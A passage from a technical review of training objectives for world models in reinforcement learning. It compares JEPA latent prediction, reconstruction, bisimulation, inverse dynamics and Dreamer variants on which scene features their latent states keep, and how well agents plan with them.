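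| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Decoder-based model | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Training on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

Only the decoder-based model recorded both useful dots. The JEPA trained with VICReg located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained encoder did. Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs captured only the stationary dot, but this seems too strong for the one trained with SimCLR. Its error on the random dot was 0.193, close to the 0.180 of a model trained on the true positions, so it may have recorded where the moving dots started without learning how actions move them.

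### Later reports of the same failure

Four years later, *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) calls the problem an unsolved flaw. The paper trained LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA world model that uses SIGReg, on videos of a simulated robot with fixed noise added. With noise half as bright as the image, the model learned none of the environment's dynamics, and a linear probe could not locate the robot's hand or the cube.

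Noise can cause trouble even when it isn't completely fixed. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) varied how long the noise persists, using the moving dot and real video of a pendulum. Contrastive models failed once the noise lasted about as long as a recording. With a two-entry state, the pendulum's angle normally formed a ring, but fixed noise broke the ring into clusters, one for each recording.

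Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, found the failure without adding noise. In their version of Pong, six numbers describe everything except velocities, so the latent state, with 192 entries, has plenty of room for them. They tested it with powerful nonlinear probes, for which an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. LeWorldModel's error was 0.003 on the slowly changing scoreboard but 1.00 on both the ball and the bats. An untrained encoder's error on the ball was 0.14, so training had removed information that was there at the start.

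Tuning mostly fixed Pong, bringing the ball's error down to 0.16, but not the two more complicated games. In one of them, a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus. The dinosaur's error fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and then rose back to 1 by step 20,000, with no sign of the problem in the training loss.

### Taking away the advantage of standing still

One remedy is to make a fixed background useless for the training task. Gulati and Nemenman did this by taking the wrong answers that the contrastive model must reject from other moments of the same recording. The background is then identical in the right and wrong answers, so the model has to use something that moves. Under fixed noise, the probe error fell to about that of a model trained on the true positions or angles. The recording has to cover a representative range of the system's motion, and noise that lasts about as long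 as the recording still causes errors.

SIGReg can be changed in a similar way, to require variety across time as well as between recordings. With tuning, this version lowered the average probe error in Pong from LeWorldModel's 0.061 to 0.008, but errors in the other two games were still about 0.3.

Subtracting one frame from the next removes a fixed background. MotionJEPA uses a second encoder to represent the difference between two frames and trains the main latent states to predict that representation. With the same settings in all three games, the average errors were 0.004, 0.021 and 0.061. Karmann and colleagues also tested planning in four simulated control tasks with a fixed wood-grain background.

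| Training method | Success, 25 steps | Success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| SIGReg across time as well | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Inverse dynamics | 77.2% | 59.3% |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 86.4% | 71.6% |

These are large gains, but the games are deterministic and the added backgrounds never change. Frame differences could bring back the opposite problem. In our scene, the variance of the difference between frames is $2v(1-\rho)$, which is 8 for the flickering screen and 0.2 for the ball. Training a state to explain what changed would therefore favor storing the flicker.

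Differences between frames also help a model represent velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that the training objective of a JEPA does not require it to represent velocity if the target encodes a single frame, and that a still picture of a goal cannot specify a velocity. The paper's method divides the latent state into a part for the current frame and a part for the change between frames, and predicts both. This improved control in three simulated tasks where the agent had to stop at a goal.

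Changing the time scale is less promising on its own. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) notes that which features count as slow depends on the time between frames, so a model may drop a feature at one frame rate and keep it at another. But predicting further ahead does not help with a fixed background, because latent prediction ranks the background first however far ahead the model predicts. Sobal and colleagues suggested a hierarchy of models with different time scales. *H-JEPA* builds such a hierarchy, but still argues for adding inverse dynamics to prevent what it calls slow-feature collapse.

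Giving the predictor the actions is not enough either, because the JEPAs in the moving-dot experiment already had them. Inverse dynamics, which makes the state itself reflect the action, worked very well for the controlled dot but lost the stationary one.

### Straight paths for planning

Coherence can also make the latent state easier to plan in. A planner often looks for actions that bring the predicted state close to the goal state. If the path between them curves, the straight-line distance can be a poor measure of progress.

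Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, add a penalty on curvature to the latent prediction loss. With $v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$ for the step between two states, the penalty is:

$$1-\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}$$

The penalty is zero when the state keeps moving in the same direction, however fast it moves. A state that circles a ring in eight equal steps is perfectly coherent, but it has a penalty of 0.29 because it turns 45 degrees at each step.

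Their theory covers linear dynamics $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t$ and a planner that improves $K$ actions by gradient descent. This is slow when the cost is much steeper in some directions than in others, and the condition number $\kappa$ measures that ratio. If $A$ differs from the identity matrix by at most $\varepsilon<1$, then, with as many action dimensions as latent ones and an invertible $B$:

$$\kappa\le\kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

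For five steps, the last factor is about 5 when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 142 when $\varepsilon=0.3$.

In the experiments, the planner chose a whole sequence of actions in advance. All three versions in the table use features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and the last two also train a small network on top of it.

| Task | DINOv2 features alone | With a trained network | With straightening too |
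|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a door | 52.7% | 80.0% | 90.7% |
| U-shaped maze | 35.3% | 44.0% | 94.0% |
| Medium maze | 40.8% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 56.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% |

Penalising the size of each step instead, which rewards slowness, did not improve block pushing, and strong penalties made it worse. So the benefit seems to come from straightness rather than slowness. The benefit of straightening was less consistent for goals 50 steps away. When the planner could revise its plan, straightening raised the success rate in the medium maze from 72% to 88%, but the rate for block pushing went from 26.7% to 24.0%, well within the variation between tests.

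Straightness alone is a poor measure of quality, because a state can have straight paths after losing most of the scene. In Karmann and colleagues' work on Pong, the inverse-dynamics model had the straightest paths, about 1.2 times as long as a straight line, but its state included neither the ball nor the score. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) found that LeWorldModel had the straightest paths in a task with a robot and a cube, despite its lower planning success.

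Straightening also doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping fixed backgrounds, because they cancel out of $v_t$. It doesn't control how actions change the state either. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) addresses this by training the model so that similar actions move the latent state in similar directions.

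## Features that matter but cannot be predicted

A fixed background is easy to predict and often useless to an agent. The lamp in our scene can't be predicted, because a coin toss turns it on or off at each step, but an agent may still need to know its setting. Suppose the setting indicates which of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and the other button gives 0. An agent that knows the setting can get a reward of 1 at every step, while one that doesn't can only guess and averages 0.5.

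### The argument from the lamp

The argument that a predictive state can lose the lamp has four premises:

1. The lamp's current setting gives no information about any later frame.
2. A minimal predictive state separates two histories only if they lead to different forecasts of later frames.
3. The best action depends on the lamp's setting.
4. The agent chooses its action from the latent state alone.

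The state is therefore the same whether the lamp is on or off. The agent must act the same way in both cases, so it presses the wrong button half the time.

Premise 2 applies only to minimal states, since a larger state can keep unpredictable detail without making the forecast of later frames worse. Latent prediction, by contrast, penalises keeping information about the lamp, just as it does for the flickering screen.

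### If reward is part of the future

One reply is that the future includes rewards as well as frames. Huang's *VJEPA* similarly defines a state as sufficient for control if, for any sequence of actions, the distribution of future task variables depends on the history only through the state. If the payment is a task variable, a state that omits the lamp's setting fails this test, because the payment for a given button can be predicted with certainty from that setting but has even odds without it.

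The reply is correct as a point about definitions, but it works only if the model also knows the actions. Let $L$ be the lamp's setting, $a$ the button and $r$ the payment, and suppose the agent presses buttons at random. Then:

$$I(L;r)=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad I(L;r\mid a)=1\text{ bit}$$

Random presses earn a reward half the time whichever way the lamp is set, so the lamp does not help a model that predicts rewards without knowing the actions. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) splits the latent state into a part that matters for the task and a part that doesn't, and requires the irrelevant part to have no mutual information with the reward. The lamp meets that requirement in data from random actions.

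Redefining the future doesn't change what an existing encoder learns, either. A JEPA that trains on video without rewards has no reward in its loss. Designers often train encoders this way because they don't yet know the agent's task.

### If the policy also sees the frame

Premise 4 is false for an agent whose policy receives the current frame along with the latent state. The policy can read the lamp's setting from the pixels, so the state doesn't need to hold it. This solves the problem of choosing the current action, but the policy needs its own frame encoder, which gives up part of the benefit of compressing frames. This approach also fails if the lamp goes dark before the agent can reach a button, because the setting then has to be in memory.

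Planning adds a difficulty because a world model simulates futures without real frames. Suppose the agent can go to the room with the lamp or to another room where every button gives a reward of 0.7. The lamp room is better because the agent will see the lamp there and get a reward of 1 per step. A model without the lamp predicts a reward of 0.5 there, so the planner chooses the other room. Seeing the current frame doesn't help, because the choice depends on the lamp's future settings. No model can forecast those settings, but one that includes the lamp can simulate it as on in half the futures and off in the other half, with the agent pressing the right button each time. The model has to sample the setting, because the agent can't choose the right button from an average of on and off.

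### A controlled test

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested the argument with a two-by-two design. A feature is controllable if the agent's actions change it and exogenous if they don't. It is relevant if it determines the reward. The lamp is exogenous and relevant.

The main test world produces grey images of 12 by 12 pixels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner shows a single bit, over a striped background that moves in a perfectly predictable way. When the bit is relevant, the agent earns 1 if its action matches the bit. Actions toggle a controllable bit, while an exogenous bit repeats its last value with a probability that Pendharkar can set. At 0.5 the exogenous bit is random, and at 1 it never changes. Adjusting this probability changes how predictable the bit is without changing its relevance.

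Pendharkar trained the same encoder, with a 128-entry latent state, on six objectives. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the bit, where guessing scores 0.5. It leaves out inverse dynamics, whose result depends on how the agent acted.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
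| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| JEPA with actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA trained for controllability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA trained on rewards too | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction kept the bit whether or not it mattered, while the reward-trained JEPA kept it only when it mattered. The plain JEPA lost it even though its state had not collapsed (its effective rank was about 40). A separate estimate of mutual information matched the probe results. It was about zero for the plain JEPA and the full bit for reconstruction and the reward-trained JEPA.

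The JEPA's accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the bit was. In a second world with 32-by-32 images, it rose from 0.61 for a coin-toss bit to 1.00 for a constant one, while reconstruction scored 1.00 throughout. Enlarging the state from 16 to 1,024 entries in the main world raised the JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. In the linear version of our scene, a variance penalty made the encoder store noise once it had spare entries. A nonlinear encoder can probably fill spare entries with different functions of the predictable stripes instead.

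Labeling a small share of transitions with rewards was enough to recover the bit. The probe scored 0.72 with reward labels on 1% of the transitions, 0.77 with 2%, and 1.00 with 5%. Pendharkar counts anything above 0.75 as recovery, so the 2% result only just qualifies. The labels are also unusually informative here, because the action and the reward together reveal the bit exactly, and real rewards are seldom that direct.

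The JEPA with actions scored only 0.51 on a controllable bit, though it could have predicted that bit perfectly, because the current bit and the action determine the next one. Unpredictability can't explain that failure, so it may not fully explain why the same model failed on the exogenous bit. The plain JEPA provides better evidence that unpredictability was the cause, because it did find the bit when the bit was constant.

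Pendharkar presents the study as proof that the failure exists and makes no claim about how common it is. The worlds are tiny and artificial, and most results are averages of three training runs. Pendharkar probes the latent states but does not train an agent on them. Nobody has shown the same failure in a large pretrained video model.

### Unpredictable features that help predict others

Levy and colleagues replied to Pendharkar in October 2026 that a JEPA selects features as a set. A traffic light may change unpredictably, but its colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the best encoder keeps the set of features $S$ that maximises:

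$$I(S_t;S_{t+1})$$

The sets being compared take up the same number of bits. Suppose the light is a coin toss and the cyclist's next move depends only on the light. A state that holds the light and the cyclist takes up 2 bits and provides 1 bit of information about its own next value. If the state holds our lamp instead of the light, it provides 0 bits, because neither the lamp nor the cyclist's last move helps predict the next value of either. A state that holds two bits of a fixed background provides 2 bits, more than either of the others.

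The theory is therefore consistent with Pendharkar's view of an isolated lamp, but not of a light that affects the rest of the scene. To test this, Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs with a three-entry state on images containing two photographs and a light set by a coin toss. One photograph changed at each step. The more often the light determined which photograph changed, the better a probe could read the light from the state, even though the light's own future stayed random. In another test, a loss for reconstructing one image also strengthened the representation of a second image that the first helped to predict. A designer may therefore be able to preserve a feature by targeting something connected to it.

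Real traffic lights affect a lot of what a camera records, so premise 1 will often be false outside the laboratory. The premise is most plausible for signals that matter only to the agent.

### Bisimulation

Instead of asking what a feature predicts, a designer can ask whether the agent needs it. Bisimulation treats two states as equivalent if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. This is too strict for real data, where two states almost never match exactly. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) therefore replaces it with a distance. In the form that Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, uses, the distance is:

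$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[\,|R(s,a)-R(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P(s',a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $P$ the distribution of next states and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. $W_d$ is the least average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the lamp is on in one state and off in the other, each button's reward differs by 1 and the next states have the same distribution, so the distance between the two states is 1. Bisimulation therefore keeps the lamp, but it merges states that differ only in the flickering screen or the watermark, which don't affect the reward.

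The maximum over all actions is hard to compute from images, and it includes actions that no sensible agent would take. Castro therefore introduced an on-policy version, which averages the reward over one policy's actions but can discard information about the lamp.

| Policy | Expected reward, lamp on | Expected reward, lamp off | On-policy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random presses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
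| Always the button that pays when the lamp is on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always the right button | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once the agent has learned to use the lamp, the metric no longer separates the two settings. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the general problem that a policy can balance its actions so that two different states look alike. Pendharkar gives the exogenous bit an on-policy distance of 1, but by Castro's definition the distance is 0 for the random actions in the experiments.

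*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) calls on-policy bisimulation "too permissive" when the right actions differ but the rewards don't. Its metric compares the best actions instead of the rewards, so the distance between the two lamp settings is 1. In one test on a jumping game with altered training images, agents trained with this metric solved 87.0% of unseen tasks, compared with 41.4% for on-policy bisimulation. The metric requires a good policy for the training tasks before it can compare any states.

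Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trains an encoder so that distances between latent states match an on-policy distance. For two observations $i$ and $j$, the loss is:

$$\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(z_i,a_i),\hat P(z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

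The rewards come from the actions the agent took. With random presses, two rewards differ half the time whether or not the lamp settings match, so this loss can't train the encoder to record the lamp. The full method may still learn it, because the agent's estimates of action values also train the encoder, and the value of each button depends on the lamp. Zhang and colleagues reason that states close together in their metric are likely to share their best actions. The lamp is an exception, because the best button changes with its setting but the metric doesn't register the difference. Their theory doesn't cover this case because it defines reward as a function of the state alone.

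The method is good at ignoring distractions, as it was designed to be. In simulated motorway driving, the car averaged 179 metres, compared with 123 for an agent with no separate representation loss. When Zhang and colleagues put ordinary videos behind simulated robots, the method also beat the reconstruction-based and contrastive methods, although a reconstruction-based agent generally did best on plain backgrounds. But the encoder can discard anything that doesn't affect the training reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that an encoder trained for walking should also work for running, but not for picking up objects.

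*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds an on-policy bisimulation loss to a JEPA world model, again to remove distractions. Because this loss averages over the policy's actions, it could have the same problem with the lamp.

### Value equivalence and MuZero

Value equivalence applies the test of usefulness to the whole model. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state:

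$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same Bellman updates. Whether a model has to represent the lamp depends on the set. If the set includes a policy that always presses the same button, the update changes by 1 with the lamp's setting, so the model has to represent it. If the set contains only random presses, or only the best policy, a model that ignores the lamp can be equivalent to one that represents it.

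Grimm argues that this principle underlies the success of MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model. Ni and colleagues classify MuZero's ideal latent state as one that gives the correct expected reward and the correct value of every action. Each condition requires the latent state to represent the lamp, but not the tree, or the ball if it has no effect on the reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) counts leaving such things out as an advantage, because ordinary model learning can use capacity on things unrelated to the task. Leaving them out becomes a disadvantage when the task changes.

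### Inverse dynamics

Inverse dynamics needs actions but no rewards. With $h$ for the network that infers the action, the loss is:

$$\lVert h(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2$$

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) adds this term to latent prediction as the only protection against collapse. The term works because $h$ can do no better than guess the average action when the state is constant. In a world with one dot that the agent moves in two dimensions, nearly all the variation in a 64-entry state lay in two directions. When Ivashkov and colleagues added a dot that moves by itself, the number of directions still matched only the number of dimensions the agent controls.

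That selectivity removes the lamp along with the distractions. In Pendharkar's experiment with random actions, a probe on the inverse-dynamics model scored 0.52 for the exogenous relevant bit. It scored 1.00 when the training data came from a policy that usually chose the right action, because the bit then helps predict the action and the encoder has to keep it. Training on recordings of a skilled agent could therefore make the encoder keep the lamp without reward labels, but only because the recorded actions are already mostly correct.

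*CF-JEPA* (2026) builds the restriction into the agent by splitting the latent state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part and using only the controllable part for control. The paper acknowledges that this can't capture things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object that blocks the view. *CausalDreamer* (2026) divides its latent state into four groups, by controllability and by relevance to reward, so one of them can hold the lamp. It trains the reward-relevant groups to predict the reward.

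### Which information objectives suffice for control

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which objectives guarantee a state that supports the best policy, whatever the reward. They compared three:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward:}\quad & I(z_{t+1};z_t,a_t)\\
\text{state-only:}\quad & I(z_{t+k};z_t)\\
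\text{inverse:}\quad & I(a_t;z_{t+k}\mid z_t)
\end{aligned}$$

"Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?" proves that maximising forward information is sufficient and gives counterexamples for the state-only and inverse objectives. The state-only objective can merge states from which random actions lead to the same places, even if the agent should act differently in each. The inverse objective can leave out things the agent doesn't control. Also requiring the state to predict its immediate reward doesn't fix the inverse objective, because two states with equal rewards now may need different actions to reach a reward later. In each counterexample, the agent earned half the best possible return.

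Rakelly and colleagues also trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions from a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The encoder trained with the inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly, and the agent using it learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the agent has to open a gripper to catch the fruit. A single action completely determines the gripper's next setting, so the current setting predicts nothing without the actions, and the encoder trained with the state-only objective discarded that setting. The forward objective worked in both games.

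The fruit is exogenous and relevant, but it falls predictably, so the game doesn't test a case like the lamp. The proof doesn't cover the lamp either, because it assumes that reward depends only on the state, whereas in the lamp example reward depends on which button the agent presses. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the forward objective can fail in this situation, because it doesn't have to keep a random feature that doesn't help predict the next state.

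If the next frame shows the payment, for instance on a score display, the theorem applies to the lamp again. The table gives the information each objective gains when the state stores the lamp as well as the display, assuming the presses are random and the camera can't see them.

| Objective | Payment never shown | Payment shown in the next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| State-only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
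| Inverse | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Encoding the lamp helps the forward objective, because the lamp and the button together determine the payment, and it helps the inverse objective, because the lamp and the payment together reveal the button. It doesn't help the state-only objective, because without the actions the payment is still a 50/50 chance.

A score display would therefore be a simple way to keep the lamp in the latent state of a model that receives the actions, though it may not be enough when the latent state is small. By Levy and colleagues' measure, storing the lamp and the display takes 2 bits and makes 1 bit predictable, while storing 2 bits of fixed background makes 2 bits predictable.

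## Evidence from agents that plan and act

A probe can show that a latent state encodes a lamp or a ball, but only an agent's performance can show whether encoding that object improves decisions. The cleanest comparison is between agents that differ only in the objective used to learn the latent state. Researchers seldom achieve this completely, because a new loss often requires extra networks and works best with different settings.

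### Three objectives under one learning algorithm

Ni and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the training objective in the experiments that accompany their conditions on latent states. They used one reinforcement learning algorithm and trained its encoder with latent prediction, next-observation prediction or no extra loss. In all three versions, the agent's estimates of action values also trained the encoder. The agents did not plan with their forecasts, so differences in score should come from the latent state.

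The first tasks used simulated robots, which the agent observed as lists of 17 to 376 numbers, depending on the robot. Ni and colleagues trained each version 12 times per robot, for 500,000 steps. Latent prediction far outscored the version with no extra loss on every robot except the humanoid, which has the longest observation list.

They then appended between 16 and 256 fresh random numbers to each observation, like our flickering screen, and trained for 1.5 million steps. As the noise grew, scores fell much faster with observation prediction than with latent prediction. Neither objective rewards an encoder for storing such noise, but a loss on observations still includes the error in forecasting it. When 256 of 273 numbers are noise, that error probably outweighs the useful part of the training signal. The version with no extra loss did even worse than observation prediction, although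 it doesn't have to forecast the noise. On a four-legged robot with 128 noise numbers, every version did badly.

The ranking of the two objectives reversed on 20 tasks in small grid worlds, where the agent sees only nearby cells and gets a reward only for completing the task. With nine training runs per task, observation prediction scored highest on average, followed by latent prediction and then the version with no extra loss. These worlds are deterministic and their observations contain no noise, so predicting every detail of the observation wastes little effort.

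Ni and colleagues also tried training the encoder on forecasts and immediate rewards, without the action-value estimates. This clearly lowered scores for latent prediction but affected observation prediction less. An encoder trained on latent prediction therefore seems to depend more on what the agent learns about its task.

One paper recommends latent prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with rare rewards. Its grid worlds have both rare rewards and clean observations, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. The experiments also use no camera images and don't test reconstruction of the current observation.

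### Replacing Dreamer's decoder

Dreamer's policy learns from latent states, so researchers can test reconstruction more directly by replacing the decoder's loss and leaving the rest of the agent largely unchanged.

In R2-Dreamer, Morihira and colleagues train a linear map from the latent state to match the encoder's output for the current image. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch, between entry $i$ of the mapped state and entry $j$ of the encoder's output. The loss is:

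$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first term trains the state to track each entry of the encoder's output, and the second, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.0005, discourages entries from duplicating one another. Correlation ignores scale, so an entry that responds to a tiny ball can count as much as one that responds to the whole background. This helps only if the encoder's output contains information about the ball. The loss has no future target, so any forecasting comes from the other parts of Dreamer's training.

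R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per task. It clearly outperformed the other decoder-free agents and DreamerV3 on the five tasks with shrunken objects. These tasks shrink the ball to a twelfth of its usual size, the point that the agent steers to a sixth, and the pole that it balances to a twentieth of its usual width. Randomly shifting R2-Dreamer's training images by a few pixels, which many decoder-free agents need to avoid collapse, significantly lowered its scores on these tasks. A shift of that size can matter a lot when the target is only a few pixels wide.

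The comparison with DreamerV3 is not perfectly controlled, because its scores come from its creators' code, whereas Morihira and colleagues built R2-Dreamer on their own reimplementation. Training times are easier to compare because they include runs of both methods in the same code and on the same graphics card, where a million steps took 4.4 hours for R2-Dreamer and 7.0 hours for Dreamer. The original Dreamer code took 6.6 hours.

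Simply deleting the decoder works badly. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, measured the effect in Crafter, a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Their agent predicts the encoder's output for the next frame, and they removed parts of its training one at a time. The table gives averages and standard deviations over seven runs of a million steps for the agents they trained, while the DreamerV3 figures come from earlier publications.

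| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with decoder | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward prediction does not train the world model | 12.7 ± 1.6% | – |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL terms | 6.3 ± 1.9% | – |
| Dreamer-CDP without latent prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2% | – |
| MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |

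Hauri and Zenke conclude that their decoder-free agent, Dreamer-CDP, matches Dreamer. That is fair for the Crafter score, where the difference could easily be chance ($p=0.10$). The score favours breadth, so reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises it more than improving a familiar one from 90% to 100%. Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward than Dreamer. If each average comes from seven runs, its reward is about 2.6 standard errors lower, while its Crafter score is about 1.7 standard errors higher. Dreamer-CDP may therefore have explored more widely but performed routine tasks less reliably.

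Training the world model to predict reward also mattered. When Hauri and Zenke stopped reward prediction from training the world model, the score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%, even though the policy still learned from rewards.

### Does the target have to be in the future?

R2-Dreamer's target is the current frame and Dreamer-CDP's is the next one, but the two agents differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether the timing matters. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of timing. In NE-Dreamer, the paper's agent, a small transformer takes the history of latent states and actions and predicts the encoder's output for the next frame. The loss has the same form as R2-Dreamer's.

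Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four first-person tasks in 3D rooms, where an agent has to remember what it saw and where. Each agent had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps, in five separate runs. NE-Dreamer scored far higher than DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro, a decoder-free agent that relies on shifted images. When they kept the transformer but changed the target from the next frame to the current one, almost all of the gain disappeared. Removing the transformer also made the agent much worse.

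The result of changing the target is strong evidence that forecasting helps on tasks that need memory. NE-Dreamer's lead over DreamerV3 is harder to interpret because the two agents differ in the transformer, the timing of the target and the space in which the loss measures error. Training an agent with the same transformer and a decoder that predicts the next frame would help separate their effects.

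Bredis and colleagues also froze the trained models and fitted new decoders to their latent states to see what the states contained. In the images decoded from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, an object that mattered to the task could appear in one frame and fade in the next, although the scene had not changed. NE-Dreamer kept such objects more consistently.

This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that a sequence model under a reconstruction loss benefits from remembering. However, DreamerV3 weakens that benefit because it doesn't penalize the first nat of new information in each frame. If an object takes less than a nat to record, the model may be able to read it again from every frame without penalty, so it gains little by carrying it forward. An experimenter could test this possible explanation by varying the unpenalized amount.

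On standard control tasks, where the camera shows most of what the agent needs, NE-Dreamer only matched DreamerV3. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether it would match DreamerV3 on tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

### Moving backgrounds

Some decoder-free agents have an advantage on tasks that involve small objects or long memory. The largest reported advantage is on tasks with distracting backgrounds, as the variance and predictability scores would suggest. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compares Dreamer with two decoder-free agents. One maximises the information that its latent state shares with the observations, and the other predicts the output of a slowly updated encoder. All three reached similar final scores on plain backgrounds.

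When simple moving distractors crossed the picture, the information-maximising agent matched or exceeded Dreamer on two tasks, and it led by a wide margin when controlling a running robot. With natural videos in the background, it was far ahead on every task, and Dreamer made little progress. The other decoder-free agent also fell far behind on these videos, so removing the decoder is not enough to make an agent ignore the background. The objective that replaces it matters a great deal.

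An agent that finds small objects may not also ignore moving backgrounds. The two problems require different things from the loss, because a ball that covers four pixels contributes little variance, while a moving video contributes a lot and is partly predictable. Morihira and colleagues suggest that R2-Dreamer might ignore moving backgrounds, but they leave the test to future work.

### A planner that does better without a decoder

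In the Dreamer variants of Morihira, Hauri and Bredis and their colleagues, rewards helped to train the world model. LeWorldModel, the JEPA whose loss combines latent prediction with SIGReg, learns from recorded observations and actions without any rewards. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use it to plan directly. The planner encodes a picture of the goal, tries 300 sequences of actions in the model, and measures how far the predicted state $\hat z_H$ at the end of each sequence is from the encoded goal $z_g$:

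$$\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$$

It keeps the best 30 sequences, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats.

In one task, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The training data are 20,000 expert recordings averaging 196 steps. In each test, the agent has 50 steps to reach a state from 25 steps later in a recording. The planner succeeded in 96.0 ± 2.8% of trials with the standard model, and in 86.0 ± 7.5% when training also included a reconstruction loss.

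This is weak evidence that reconstruction harms planning. Maes and colleagues used 50 trials and three training runs to measure how much results vary between runs. If they did the same here, the difference is five trials in 50, or about twice its standard error, which is not convincing with so few runs. Other changes to the model had effects of similar size. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the predictor during training, lowered success to 78%, and enlarging the predictor lowered it to 86.7%. Maes and colleagues also developed their settings for a model without a decoder, so the version with one might have needed different settings. The result does show that this model can plan well on this task without reconstruction.

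Latent prediction may already capture what planning needs, while reconstruction may add irrelevant visual detail. Linear probes support the first claim for the block-pushing task. Their estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.97 for the agent's position, 0.99 for the block's position and 0.90 for the block's angle.

The same kind of model lost more information in a 3D task with a robot arm and a cube. A linear probe of its latent state predicted the cube's position with a correlation of 0.997, but the gripper's rotation with a correlation of only 0.12. A nonlinear probe raised the correlation for rotation to 0.21. With frozen DINOv2 features, the linear and nonlinear probes reached 0.83 and 0.92 for rotation. A task that depends on turning the gripper correctly might therefore benefit from a training objective that preserves more of the image.

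Planning also depends on more than the information a state contains. In a simple two-room task, linear probes recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel and an older JEPA, but planning worked better with the older model. Planning also worked better with DINOv2 features than with LeWorldModel, although a linear probe recovered the position less accurately from those features.

### A robot policy that does better with one

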